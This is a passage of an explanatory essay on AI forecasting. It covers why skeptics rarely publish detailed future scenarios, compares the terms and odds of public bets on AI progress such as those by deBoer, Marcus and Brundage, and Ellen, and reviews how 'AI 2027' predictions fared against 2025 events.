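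The central disagreement is about what happens when AI improves itself. The AI Futures Project expected self-improvement to start within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important limits lie outside the AI, in the difficulty of building and deploying it in the real world, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. Someone who agrees with them has to cut the second half of the story, not just move the intelligence explosion to 2040.

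They overstate the difficulty, though. Their joint article with the *AI 2027* team shows that the two sides can agree about most of the next few years. Newman thinks their thesis mostly comes down to the claims that no shortcut leads to an AI clever and versatile enough to behave unlike every earlier technology, and that people will choose to keep AI under human supervision despite the temptation not to. One can consistently accept the first claim and doubt the second. That gives roughly the Vastum story, in which companies and governments hand important decisions to mediocre AI.

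It's also hard for skeptics to work on a story together, because they disagree about what will fail. Marcus thinks the problem is the method, Zitron thinks it's the money, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption even if the method keeps working.

These differences are substantive. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Zitron called the launch embarrassing and added it to his evidence that the bubble was in trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a company learning to make useful products instead of racing to build superintelligence, and suggested that GPT-5 was a success in that light. A joint scenario would have needed two incompatible accounts of the same week, and by 2028 the skeptics' accounts would have even less in common. Marcus's would have researchers looking for a replacement for language models, Zitron's would have insolvency administrators selling off data centres, and Narayanan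 and Kapoor's would have models that were better than ever while a hospital was still deciding whether to use them.

Believers also disagree about the details, but they share a turning point. Max Harms thought *AI 2027* was wrong to have a single leading company and to show China falling behind, and too keen on humanoid robots. But in the version of his comments on MIRI's website, he praises its emphasis on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Almost everyone with short timelines can agree that this is the story's turning point. Skeptics have no equivalent, since the events that would prove Zitron right might not show whether Marcus and Narayanan are right.

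This helps explain why nobody has organised a skeptics' *AI 2027* with several authors and hundreds of reviewers, but it doesn't explain why an individual skeptic hasn't written one. Marcus, for example, could describe 2028 without Zitron's agreement.

### Can skeptics make a living?

The blogger who wrote the Vastum story suggests that people who doubt AI's abilities have little incentive to write about them in depth, while people who promote AGI stand to make money or fear the apocalypse. The blogger therefore urges readers to support the skeptics they can find. But the same passage recommends four skeptical newsletters and podcasts, including Marcus's and Zitron's, so skeptics must have some incentive to write.

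Ed Zitron is the obvious test of whether AI skepticism is less rewarded. In *Thank You*, he called his newsletter "a kind of side project" that he writes while running a public relations firm. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a *Wired* profile by Tommy Craggs, which put the newsletter at more than 80,000 subscribers and noted that his podcast had reached Spotify's top 20 for technology. In *About Where's Your Ed At*, where he invites advertisers, Zitron reports a higher figure of 105,000 subscribers and says that 55 to 60 percent of them open his emails. He has also written for *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*.

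Most of those subscribers presumably read for free. The premium version of Zitron's newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, costs $7 a month or $70 a year. If 1 percent of 80,000 subscribers paid for a year, that would bring in $56,000, and if 5 percent did, $280,000. These percentages are only illustrative, but even $56,000 would be decent pay for a side project. Depth, at least as measured by length, doesn't put his readers off either. The blogger Nick Heer, whom Tsai also quotes, finds it weird that Zitron advertises his newsletter by its word count, usually 5,000 to 18,000 words a week. When Craggs asked Zitron whether he had lost any public relations clients by attacking the AI industry, he said no.

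There is a market for critical books too. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil* and planned to finish another book, based on their essay about normal technology, in late 2026. Zitron has been working on a book about "why everything stopped working".

The blogger may still be right about careful skeptics. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take strong positions that leave no room for doubt. Zalewski says that people who see both merit and hype in AI don't get many podcast invitations. He argues that provocative positions attract attention, which encourages the writer to become more provocative, until the opinion becomes a personal brand. Luu thinks poorly of Zitron's reasoning and instead recommends a critic called whitequark, whose audience is much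 smaller. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, similarly complains that the media keep giving Zitron the role of AI skeptic when more qualified and sober people are available.

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best counterexample. They are measured academics, and their essay became easily the most influential thing either had done. Three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* discussed it at length within a month, and *The Economist* and *The New Yorker* covered it too. They attribute some of this to luck, because the essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027* and journalists could contrast the two.

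Readers often ask skeptics for critiques. A user named Manuel shared *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum and suggested passing it on to skeptics, explaining, "I'd love to read good critiques on this". The post didn't mention rival scenarios.

Skeptical scenarios could still attract readers. Zitron's "what if" article was among his most popular, and he has also published one called *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* His readers clearly want to know what happens next, and his articles are already long enough for a month-by-month story. Lack of reward may keep some careful skeptics quiet, but it's a poor explanation for what Zitron chooses to write.

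### Four authors and a web team

Marcus remarked of *AI 2027* that "no expense was spared", and he had a point about the production. According to the project's *About Us* page, the four authors and Scott Alexander had help from three people at Lightcone Infrastructure, who designed and built the website. Four forecasters supplied independent estimates through a company called FutureSearch, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. Austin Chen, who approved the group's fundraising page on Manifund, was a bit unimpressed by an early preview, which seemed to him to have "too many cooks in the kitchen", but he thought the team had fixed this by the launch.

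In September 2025 the AI Futures Project announced a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another $3.05 million from private donors, about $4.5 million in all. This is far more than Zitron is likely to make from subscriptions. But the money came five months after *AI 2027* was published, and the group had been asking for it to hire people and keep going until the end of 2026. The funding is therefore good evidence of how donors rewarded the scenario, but little evidence of what it cost to write. Alexander has stressed that he isn't employed by the AI Futures Project and just rewrites some of its drafts.

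Alexander said the reception of *AI 2027* had encouraged the decision to give a $30,000 grant to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at the Centre for Future Generations writes AI scenarios for European policymakers. The grant helps pay for offices, administration and a dashboard of numbers to go with the scenarios. The Centre's staff already knew the subject, which it says let them quickly find good sources on topics from computing hardware to the risks of future models. The Centre also produced "Plateau", so an organisation with researchers and some funding can write a disappointing future without being especially skeptical.

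Skeptics don't necessarily need an institute to write a scenario. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 scenario alone, and the *AI 2027* team describes it as "lower-effort". Yitzi answered *AI 2027* within days. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), whose story about the OpenConnection app runs to 2035, appeared about two months after the team called for alternatives. None of these has the research supplements or interactive charts of *AI 2027*, and none has had nearly as much attention. Money seems to matter less for writing a scenario than for getting people to notice it.

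Some skeptics also have institutional support. Narayanan and Kapoor work at Princeton and clearly don't lack the time or money to write scenarios, but they have chosen to work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents. They hope to turn it into an early warning system for when agents can do things that would transform a field, though they insist that the project is about understanding the present and not about prediction. They think effort put into prediction is wasted until people get better at measuring what AI is doing now, because without better measurement nobody will be able to settle who was right.

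Even a well-funded believer in rapid AI progress can give a slower scenario low priority. In its fundraising plans for 2025, the AI Futures Project said it was especially excited about adding an ending with longer timelines, to show that it wasn't confident about 2027. But it gave such endings only a 25 to 50 percent chance of becoming a priority, and ranked them below tabletop exercises, blog posts and meetings with policymakers.

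LessWrong readers have also disagreed about whether critics should have to write scenarios at all. One disliked the habit of asking for a whole scenario from people who only wanted to criticise one aspect of *AI 2027*. Another compared the team to someone who redecorates a neglected shared room and then hears complaints from people who never helped. A third replied that a housemate who is allergic to the new pot plants can say so without repainting the walls. This seems right for anyone with a specific objection, but the second reader's complaint is stronger against critics who reject the whole scenario. As a compromise, one commenter suggested imagining a 100-page alternative and writing only the three-page summary.

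### Reasons to frighten people

People who expect AI to kill everybody within a few years have a strong reason to put time into describing that future vividly, but people who expect chatbots to remain mediocre don't seem to have one.

*AI 2027* says it is not a recommendation or exhortation. But on its fundraising page, the group behind it complains that many influential people are barely paying attention to AGI and that society isn't ready, and it lists informing the world about its forecasts as part of the solution. People can try to be accurate and still hope that the result will alarm someone. One donor urged the group to make a film because "storytelling moves people more than facts alone". Marcus notes that Vice President Vance claims to have read *AI 2027*.

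Critics have made claims about the authors' motives that go beyond the evidence. Marcus guessed that the authors were trying to make one particular nightmare vivid, though he called the cause of AI safety noble. Zitron called them grifters and wrote that they set out to fool people who want to be fooled, but he offered no evidence for this in the free part of his article. The authors' own statements and Kokotajlo's willingness to give up equity both suggest sincere worry.

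The people who wrote serious stories about weaker AI all had something to warn about, and the weak AI was usually part of the danger. The blogger wrote the Vastum story, which ends in a nuclear war, to explain a fear that incompetent AI could ruin society. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues wanted to identify threats that people could prepare for, and the Centre for Future Generations wanted to keep officials from being caught unprepared. An author who expects a fairly ordinary future has no such danger to warn about.

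Skeptics also have fears that they consider urgent. Zitron expects a collapse that would hurt much of the stock market, and Marcus thinks that exaggerated claims about AGI are distorting national policy. They can act on these fears without describing 2029, because convincing investors or politicians that the current claims are false would achieve most of what they want. Someone who fears superintelligence can't get the same result through criticism, because most people in 2025 didn't believe in the danger and first needed help picturing it. Urgency therefore leads the two sides to write different things, even when they feel it equally. This is an inference from what they do, since neither Marcus nor Zitron has explained the choice in these terms.

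### Being marked wrong

A scenario with dates is easy to check. The *AI 2027* team says it wanted people to be able to look back years later and see who was right, but critics began judging it sooner. When Kokotajlo moved his estimates later, Marcus put "BREAKING" in the headline of *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* and welcomed Kokotajlo to his side. He wrote that many things now needed rethinking, including what to do given more realistic timelines, and promised to explain this in a later essay.

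There isn't much evidence that skeptics have responded to this by refusing to date their predictions, though that would be a natural response. Zitron comes nearest to admitting it when he remarks that extrapolating years ahead is scary, but he was mocking *AI 2027* for hiding behind made-up company names. The clearest case of lost nerve is Kokotajlo's own decision to drop the 2027 chapter of his first scenario.

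The penalty for being wrong also seems quite mild. Kokotajlo's first scenario made his name despite plenty of mistakes. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that "He got it all right," then admitted that this wasn't literally true. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024 as the scenario predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda hadn't shown up. Readers evidently forgave these mistakes because he had been right about so much else. A skeptic might not get the same credit for being right. Predicting in 2021 that chatbots would become a huge industry was impressive because it sounded strange, while a correct prediction that 2028 will resemble 2026 wouldn't sound like a prediction.

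Critics' predictions can be graded too, as Luu has shown with Zitron's, but it takes more work. Luu had to collect them from talks and very long articles, and most of the later predictions were either impossible to prove wrong or not yet due. Heer notes that when *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his failed predictions, he said he had learned a lot in the past two years, and the interview moved on. Luu found the same leniency toward optimists. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil still cite an 86 percent success rate, although Luu checked the same predictions and put it at 7 percent.

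At least one skeptic, Lunt, liked the prospect of having his predictions graded. He had been picturing himself at Christmas 2027, drinking eggnog and gloating about having been right, when he realized that it wouldn't count unless he published his predictions first.

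## What do skeptics' bets and dated predictions say about the future?

Lunt published his predictions so that he could gloat about them later. A one-sentence bet would have let him do the same. Bettors show they are serious by risking money, and they don't have to explain what happens between 2026 and 2029. Skeptics were offering bets like this before ChatGPT existed. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his prediction of AGI by 2029, but he didn't accept.

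Readers of deBoer's newsletter have argued about whether betting settles anything. One called it "a tax on bullshit", because people can otherwise get attention with wild predictions without risking anything. Another said that a bet makes people write down exactly what they expect and stops the loser from later claiming to have meant something else. A third thought betting would lead to endless disputes over definitions. The bets on AI partly support all three views.

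### deBoer's offer

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000, presumably at even odds, that AI wouldn't meaningfully disrupt the US economy in the next three years. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, lists his 17 conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for him to win. Unemployment must be no higher than 18 percent, and real GDP must be between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its starting level. The S&P 500 share index can more than triple or fall by 60 percent. Labour productivity can't grow by more than 8 percent in any year or 20 percent over all three. No occupational category can lose half its jobs. Other conditions cover inflation, profits, wages and inequality.

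Alexander answered that his median date for AGI was more like the early 2030s, and that AGI might take a few years to have such large effects. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his counter-offer: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarises an interview in which deBoer accused AI boosters of making extravagant claims and then retreating to longer deadlines when pressed. He and Alexander had not agreed on terms by then.

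The accusation is fair to some boosters. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had just predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and three years is long enough to test that. But Alexander hadn't made that prediction. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and 50 percent by 2034, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. On those numbers, the chance that AGI arrives and then upends the economy by February 2029 is well under one in three. He would have been foolish to take the bet at even odds, even if he sincerely expected the upheaval eventually.

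They also couldn't have just extended the bet to ten years and kept the same limits. GDP would pass deBoer's 35 percent limit by growing just over 3 percent a year, and the S&P 500 would pass its limit by rising about 12.5 percent a year. DeBoer might have lost his $5,000 in a fairly good decade with no AI revolution.

Kling gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning the three-year bet, but expected many or all of deBoer's limits to be breached within six or eight years. He also thought deBoer's skepticism extended beyond the bet's three years. If Kling is right, deBoer could win the bet and still be wrong about the longer period.

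### Why the limits are so wide

Many people told deBoer that he could hardly lose on an unemployment limit of 18 percent. He replied under Kling's post that AI was supposed to be about to put huge numbers of people out of work. He added that US unemployment had reached about 15 percent only a few years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it difficult to set limits that some other catastrophe wouldn't break.

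This is a general problem with betting on economic statistics. Unemployment figures don't record why people lost their jobs, so a skeptic has to set the limit high enough that a pandemic wouldn't lose them the bet. A limit that high also leaves room for AI to do a lot of damage. If AI raised unemployment from 4 percent to 17 percent, the labour market would be one of the worst in American history, and deBoer could still win the bet.

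One Manifold trader refused to bet for this reason. Growth just short of deBoer's GDP limit would be about 10 percent a year, which people would notice in their neighbours' new cars, yet the side that predicted a normal economy would still win. But deBoer would probably lose on the productivity condition first. For GDP to grow by 35 percent, productivity would have to grow by more than 20 percent, unless Americans worked many more hours. Even 20 percent over three years is about 6 percent a year, far above the usual rate.

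deBoer could also lose in a perfectly ordinary economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into broad groups and also into much narrower occupations, and he didn't specify which he meant. If he meant the narrow ones, a collapse in work for interpreters and translators might be enough to beat him. Kling imagined a tiny category falling from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A reader of deBoer's newsletter asked how often one of the many categories had halved within three years in the past, and nobody had an answer. Another proposed counting only categories with at least a million jobs, which would have fixed most of the problem.

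### Seventeen things that all have to happen

DeBoer's bet has the same weakness as a detailed scenario because he needs all 17 conditions to hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17 percent, so a skeptic could be nearly sure of each one and still probably lose.

Manifold's traders put the chance of the full set at about 60 percent in February 2026. They also priced each condition separately in a companion market, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. The condition about occupational categories was the least likely to hold, at 71 percent, and the others ranged from 78 to 92 percent. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be the product of their prices, about 8 percent. The full set can't be likelier than its least likely condition, so its chance was at most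 71 percent, and the traders' 60 percent was much closer to that limit than to 8 percent.

The obvious reason is that the conditions are correlated. An economy with 19 percent unemployment would probably also have lost many office jobs, and perhaps broken the limits on household income and share prices. For example, suppose an upheaval that breaks every limit has an 8 percent chance of happening, and that otherwise each condition has about a 98 percent chance of holding. Each condition still has a 90 percent chance overall, but the chance that all 17 hold rises from 17 percent to about 63 percent.

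Another possible explanation is that some of the prices were silly. The market implied an 8 percent chance that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, would reach 0.60 within three years. One trader thought that every condition except the occupational one had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If that's right, and the occupational condition has a 71 percent chance of holding, the full set has about a 70 percent chance even if all the conditions are independent. Correlation would then hardly matter, and the bet would mostly be about whether an occupation collapses. Traders have little reason to correct small errors when they are using play money and must wait three years for the result, so the prices can't show which explanation is better.

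One trader, a bot running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, put deBoer's chances at 85 to 90 percent, higher than the market's estimate. A human trader remarked that AI models consistently seem to give low odds to AI changing much.

Marcus was wrong to multiply the probabilities of eight steps of *AI 2027* as if they were independent. A believer who did the same with deBoer's conditions would conclude that the economy was almost certain to become abnormal, and would be equally wrong.

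A bet on a list of difficult milestones can also amount to a single bet on AI progress if the milestones are correlated. In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, betting against a set of technical milestones, such as high scores on a broad exam for language models. Progress in language models helped with several of the milestones at once, and Barnett conceded in March 2023, though he didn't ask Besiroglu to concede.

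### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus made a bet about AI's abilities with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. An ordinary adult could do some of them, such as watching a new film and knowing when to laugh. Others are much harder, such as writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

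Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he should have been about 91 percent sure of winning. Both men will donate their stakes whatever happens, and the winner chooses the charities. To try to prevent arguments about tasks that nobody attempts, they agreed that a task counts if an AI system could do it with about $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges can take months to decide.

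AI can't complete eight of the ten tasks without doing at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. Marcus would therefore win if AI did only the other seven, even if it did them perfectly. Those seven include writing persuasive legal briefs and writing large, reliable programs for people who can't program. Within a few years, AI that could do this would greatly help some lawyers and software companies and badly hurt others, and it would be very different from the buggy agents Marcus had predicted.

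Early in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance. They also gave a 99 percent chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90 percent chance that it could convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. They evidently expected AI to do many of the tasks, but not eight of them by Brundage's deadline. AI has improved so much since then, especially at mathematics, that the 83 percent estimate is no longer useful.

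### Who has bet what

The table compares the main agreed bets. The fourth column shows how likely the event would have to be for the bet to be fair, ignoring interest and any other reasons for betting.

| Event, and who bet on it | Who bet against it | Stakes, for and against | Fair if the chance is | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do eight of ten tasks (Brundage) | Marcus | $20,000 and $2,000 | 91 percent | Runs to the end of 2027 |
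| AI reaches the "superhuman coder" milestone (*AI 2027* team) | Diego Basch | $100 and $100 | 50 percent | Runs to the end of 2028 |
| *AI 2027* is as accurate as *What 2026 looks like* (*AI 2027* team) | Jan Kulveit | $100 and $800 | 11 percent | Judges decide as of April 2028 |
| US GDP per head grows 15 percent in a year (MacAskill, Albanie, Cohen) | Moll and Ho | $60,000 and $240,000 | 20 percent | Runs to the end of 2033 |
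| World output quadruples or halves (Karnofsky) | Caplan | $1,000 and $5,000 | 17 percent | Runs to the end of 2044 |
| The AI market crashes (Remmelt Ellen) | Marcus Abramovitch | $5,000 and $25,000 | 17 percent | Ellen can no longer win |

A bet's odds show more about what the bettors believe than its conditions do. Moll and Ho bet at odds that imply a 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave only a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, and even that scenario needn't bring such growth. Moll and Ho therefore probably got favorable odds by their profession's standards, though the other side could argue that the profession's estimates are too low.

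But the odds a bettor accepts can differ from what he believes. A reader commenting on Kling's post pointed out that Alexander's incentives would be odd if he owned shares. An AI boom might already make him rich, so $5,000 would mean less to him if he won than if he lost. He might then want better odds than his beliefs alone would justify. Someone who fears human extinction couldn't collect on a bet that it will happen, because nobody would be around to pay.

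Kulveit's bet is the only one in the table about a whole scenario. The *AI 2027* team gets $800 if its scenario proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's earlier one, and otherwise pays Kulveit $100. The AI Futures Project joked that it was basically giving Kulveit money. The judges will be some combination of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the top three AIs at the time. But Kulveit hasn't had to describe 2028 either. He only has to expect the new scenario to prove less accurate than the earlier one. He could expect that because he thinks progress will be slower or faster than *AI 2027* describes, or because he thinks Kokotajlo was lucky in 2021.

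### Scenarios in the fine print

Bettors do imagine strange futures, but mostly to stop each other from winning unfairly. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* include a rule that only humans count as population when calculating GDP per capita. Without it, a government that gave AIs some kind of citizenship could accidentally win the bet for Moll. Another rule measures growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count.

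In setting the terms of their bet, Caplan and Karnofsky had to consider machines producing goods in outer space. Official statistics might leave out that production if no human bought or sold any of it, so Caplan has promised to count it. He is the sole judge of the bet and says he is humbled by the trust. If either man dies before the bet is settled, nobody pays, but a substitute judge will still name a winner.

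Someone could develop these clauses into good stories about the year in which a US agency has to decide whether an AI counts as a resident, or in which factories with no people running them produce more than Germany. The bettors thought about such possibilities only long enough to write a rule, because they just needed to know who would get the money.

### A crash that wouldn't have counted

Remmelt Ellen's bet is different because he predicted that something specific would go wrong. In spring 2025 he offered to stake $3,125 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash within a year. He asked potential opponents how to define a crash, and whether it would be enough for venture capital for AI start-ups to fall 40 percent, chatbot subscriptions to fall 30 percent, or data-centre companies to fail to cover their debts.

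Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, accepted a version of the bet at worse odds for Ellen. Ellen wanted measures of investment, because he expected investors to get tired of funding companies that lost billions of dollars a year. Abramovitch worried that interest rates, tariffs or a general market fall could trip such measures, and a company's valuation can be misleading too, since executives may refuse to sell shares at a lower price. They compromised on revenue. Ellen would win if at least two of three things happened by the end of 2026:

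- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

A reader immediately noticed that the bet's criteria didn't fit what Ellen believed. He had written that the crash would most plausibly come on the investment side, while subscription revenue mostly held up. In that case, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would fall below its threshold, and Ellen would lose $5,000 even though his forecast was correct. He conceded to readers that the criteria captured his view rather indirectly, and explained how falling investment might eventually reduce revenue. Within two weeks of announcing the bet, he had lowered his estimate of his chance of winning from a quarter to an eighth, which meant he should have expected to lose $1,250 on average.

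Ellen can no longer win. OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025, about eight times the threshold, and Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $9 billion by the end of that year. By the end of February 2026, both companies had also passed the thresholds for 2026. Abramovitch has asked for his money and says he would happily make a similar bet again.

Ellen's loss is good evidence that AI companies found paying customers, but much weaker evidence about his original question, whether investors will get their money back. The bet also ran only to the end of 2026, while he had predicted a crash by 2029.

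In the comments on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a skeptic objected to people who took Anthropic's growth as a sign of AGI. The company's annualised revenue had risen 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. Six more years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times world output. The skeptic made the same point about Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain, claiming that at 15 percent growth a year it would outgrow today's US economy in 30 years. It would actually take more than 60 years, but the point about extending trends still holds.

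The skeptic then offered a bet that Anthropic would have less than $200 billion of annualised revenue by June 2027. Another commenter accepted, with the loser to give $20 to a charity of the winner's choice. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in early May 2026, so it could quadruple its sales in 13 months, becoming one of the most successful businesses in history, and the skeptic would still win. The skeptic had never denied that such success was possible, and had argued that AI could make a lot of money without being anywhere near AGI.

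### Lists with dates

Some skeptics publish lists of dated predictions without asking anyone to bet. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, posted one on 1 January 2018 about driverless cars, AI and space travel. He has reviewed his predictions every New Year since, and intends to continue until 2050. For many items, he gives only the earliest year he thinks they could happen. For example, he doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

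A prediction that gives only an earliest date is easy to prove wrong if the robot arrives sooner. But it would be equally correct if the robot arrived in 2049 or never, so it doesn't help readers judge which of those very different futures to expect. Brooks sometimes adds a latest date too, which is riskier for him and more informative for readers.

Gary Marcus predicted, among other things, that 2024 would bring no massive advance, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He has also made predictions for 2029, which traders bet on in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. They gave a 59 percent chance to his prediction that driverless taxis will be common but available in fewer than half of the world's major cities. They gave 87 percent to his prediction that specialised models will still beat general chatbots in many fields, such as board games and protein folding, and 32 percent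 to his prediction that tall humanoid robots for the home will still be demonstrations. The trader who set up the market chose to judge the results by general consensus because they considered Marcus's own marking of his 2024 list "somewhat debatable".

These predictions give a much better picture of a future world than a limit on GDP does. A reader can imagine a city in 2029 with driverless taxis and no robot butlers. But the list doesn't connect its items. It doesn't show why the taxis reached one city and not another, or whether the companies that built them made money. If one prediction fails, a reader can't tell which of the others should change.

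### The same winner in every economy

The bets on economic statistics are the least informative about what happens if the skeptic wins. Here are three invented versions of the US economy in February 2029, each assumed to meet the conditions that the table leaves out as well.

| Since February 2026 | Bust | Plateau | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | Down 8 percent | Up 6 percent | Up 18 percent |
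| S&P 500 | Down 55 percent | Up 10 percent | Up 200 percent |
| Productivity, total over three years | No change | Up 4 percent | Up 17 percent |
| Unemployment in February 2029 | 13 percent | 4.5 percent | 6 percent |
| Winner on deBoer's terms | deBoer | deBoer | deBoer |

In the first economy, pension funds would be ruined and a government would need emergency benefits. In the third, pension funds would do very well, though a government might have trouble finding enough electricity. deBoer would collect $5,000 in all three, and Moll and Ho's money would be safe in all of them.

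Caplan's bet allows for even more growth. He would win if the world economy grew by 7 percent a year, about twice its recent rate, for 20 years and ended up 3.9 times as large. A reader of deBoer's newsletter says he bet the *AI 2027* team that US growth wouldn't average more than 20 percent a year over any five-year period. He would win even if the economy doubled in five years.

The bets are still useful. If output does quadruple, Caplan will have been badly wrong, and the bet will make that hard to deny. The skeptics also gave people who expect explosive growth the clear disagreement they needed. But the skeptics' shared position is only that the economy will stay within very wide limits. Zitron expects a bust, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect useful AI to spread slowly, yet all three could accept deBoer's terms because both outcomes fall within those limits.

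Narrower bets reveal more about what skeptics expect. While discussing Ellen's bet, Vasco Grilo mentioned that his median forecast for US unemployment in 2027 was about 4 percent, while David Manheim's was above 6 percent. They agreed in outline on a bet in which Grilo would pay $2,000 if unemployment averaged more than 8 percent that year, and Manheim would pay $1,000 if it didn't. The 8 percent threshold is much more demanding than deBoer's 18 percent, but the two medians are more useful because they show what each man expects, not just what would surprise him. They don't separate AI from other causes of unemployment, however. Manheim attributed only part of the rise he expected to AI, and an ordinary recession could win him the bet.

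### Bets with an "if"

The *AI 2027* team was bored with offers to bet on whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and asked instead for conditional bets on what would follow if it did. Both sides keep their money if the explosion doesn't happen, so they can bet on its consequences without agreeing on how likely it is.

Skeptics could use the same method for the futures they expect. They could start by assuming that AI hasn't reached the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, which would win Basch his $100. They could then bet against each other on whether spending on data centres will be lower in 2029 than in 2026, whether OpenAI will still be independent, and whether the share of doctors using AI for diagnosis will have doubled. Zitron and Narayanan might well take opposite sides on data centre spending and OpenAI's independence.

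A dozen bets like these would come close to a scenario, since each would be a prediction about what happens after AI has disappointed. They would also be harder to win than deBoer's. He wins if nothing enormous happens, whereas someone betting on data-centre spending in a disappointing 2029 has to know how investors behave when the technology they paid for is late. None of the skeptics' bets in the table has a condition of this kind.

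## How have scenarios and critiques held up against events?

*AI 2027* has so far been mostly right about the direction of events and somewhat wrong about their speed. Progress was slower than the scenario predicted in 2025, but it narrowed the gap in 2026 and may now be ahead on one important measure. Most of Ed Zitron's checkable predictions have failed. Gary Marcus was right about 2025 and too pessimistic about 2026. These results don't settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because the scenario doesn't predict one until 2027.

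### Two-thirds of the speed

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 numerical predictions from the group's own scenario with what happened. It gives each a pace, where 50 percent means that events moved half as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall pace was about 65 percent.

That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The team didn't want computing power to dominate, so it averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. This less flattering method was a good choice because people most want to know how capable the AI is.

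Some results fell short of the scenario's predictions and others exceeded them. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The team also checked the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human. This had grown at 66 percent of the pace shown in the team's original graph. But that graph contained an error, and growth was 104 percent of the pace in a central version of the team's 2025 forecast.

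The team also checked the story's text and found most of it on schedule. As predicted, companies advertised AI personal assistants that few people used, and coding agents started to change programming. The story wrongly gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, when the real gap was two months at most. A reader objected that the team hadn't said which company was in front. The team admitted that a passage about training AI to follow written rules was already true in April 2025, so the team deserves little credit for it.

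In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of that rise may come from a change of method, because the team dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including SWE-bench, where its prediction had been far off. It also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had been mostly accurate. The biggest failure was a prediction about how much the public would care about AI, though the team wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. Beijing also hadn't brought its AI projects together, as it does in the chapter "China Wakes Up". But in the story China was about six months behind, which was close to the real gap of about seven.

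FutureSearch, whose staff supplied some of the scenario's original estimates, had expected superhuman coders to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. The story felt far-fetched to them at the time, but a year later they too found many of its predictions "scarily close" to reality. During 2025 the authors moved their own forecasts later, towards FutureSearch's dates, then moved them back. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

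### From 17 percent to five months ahead

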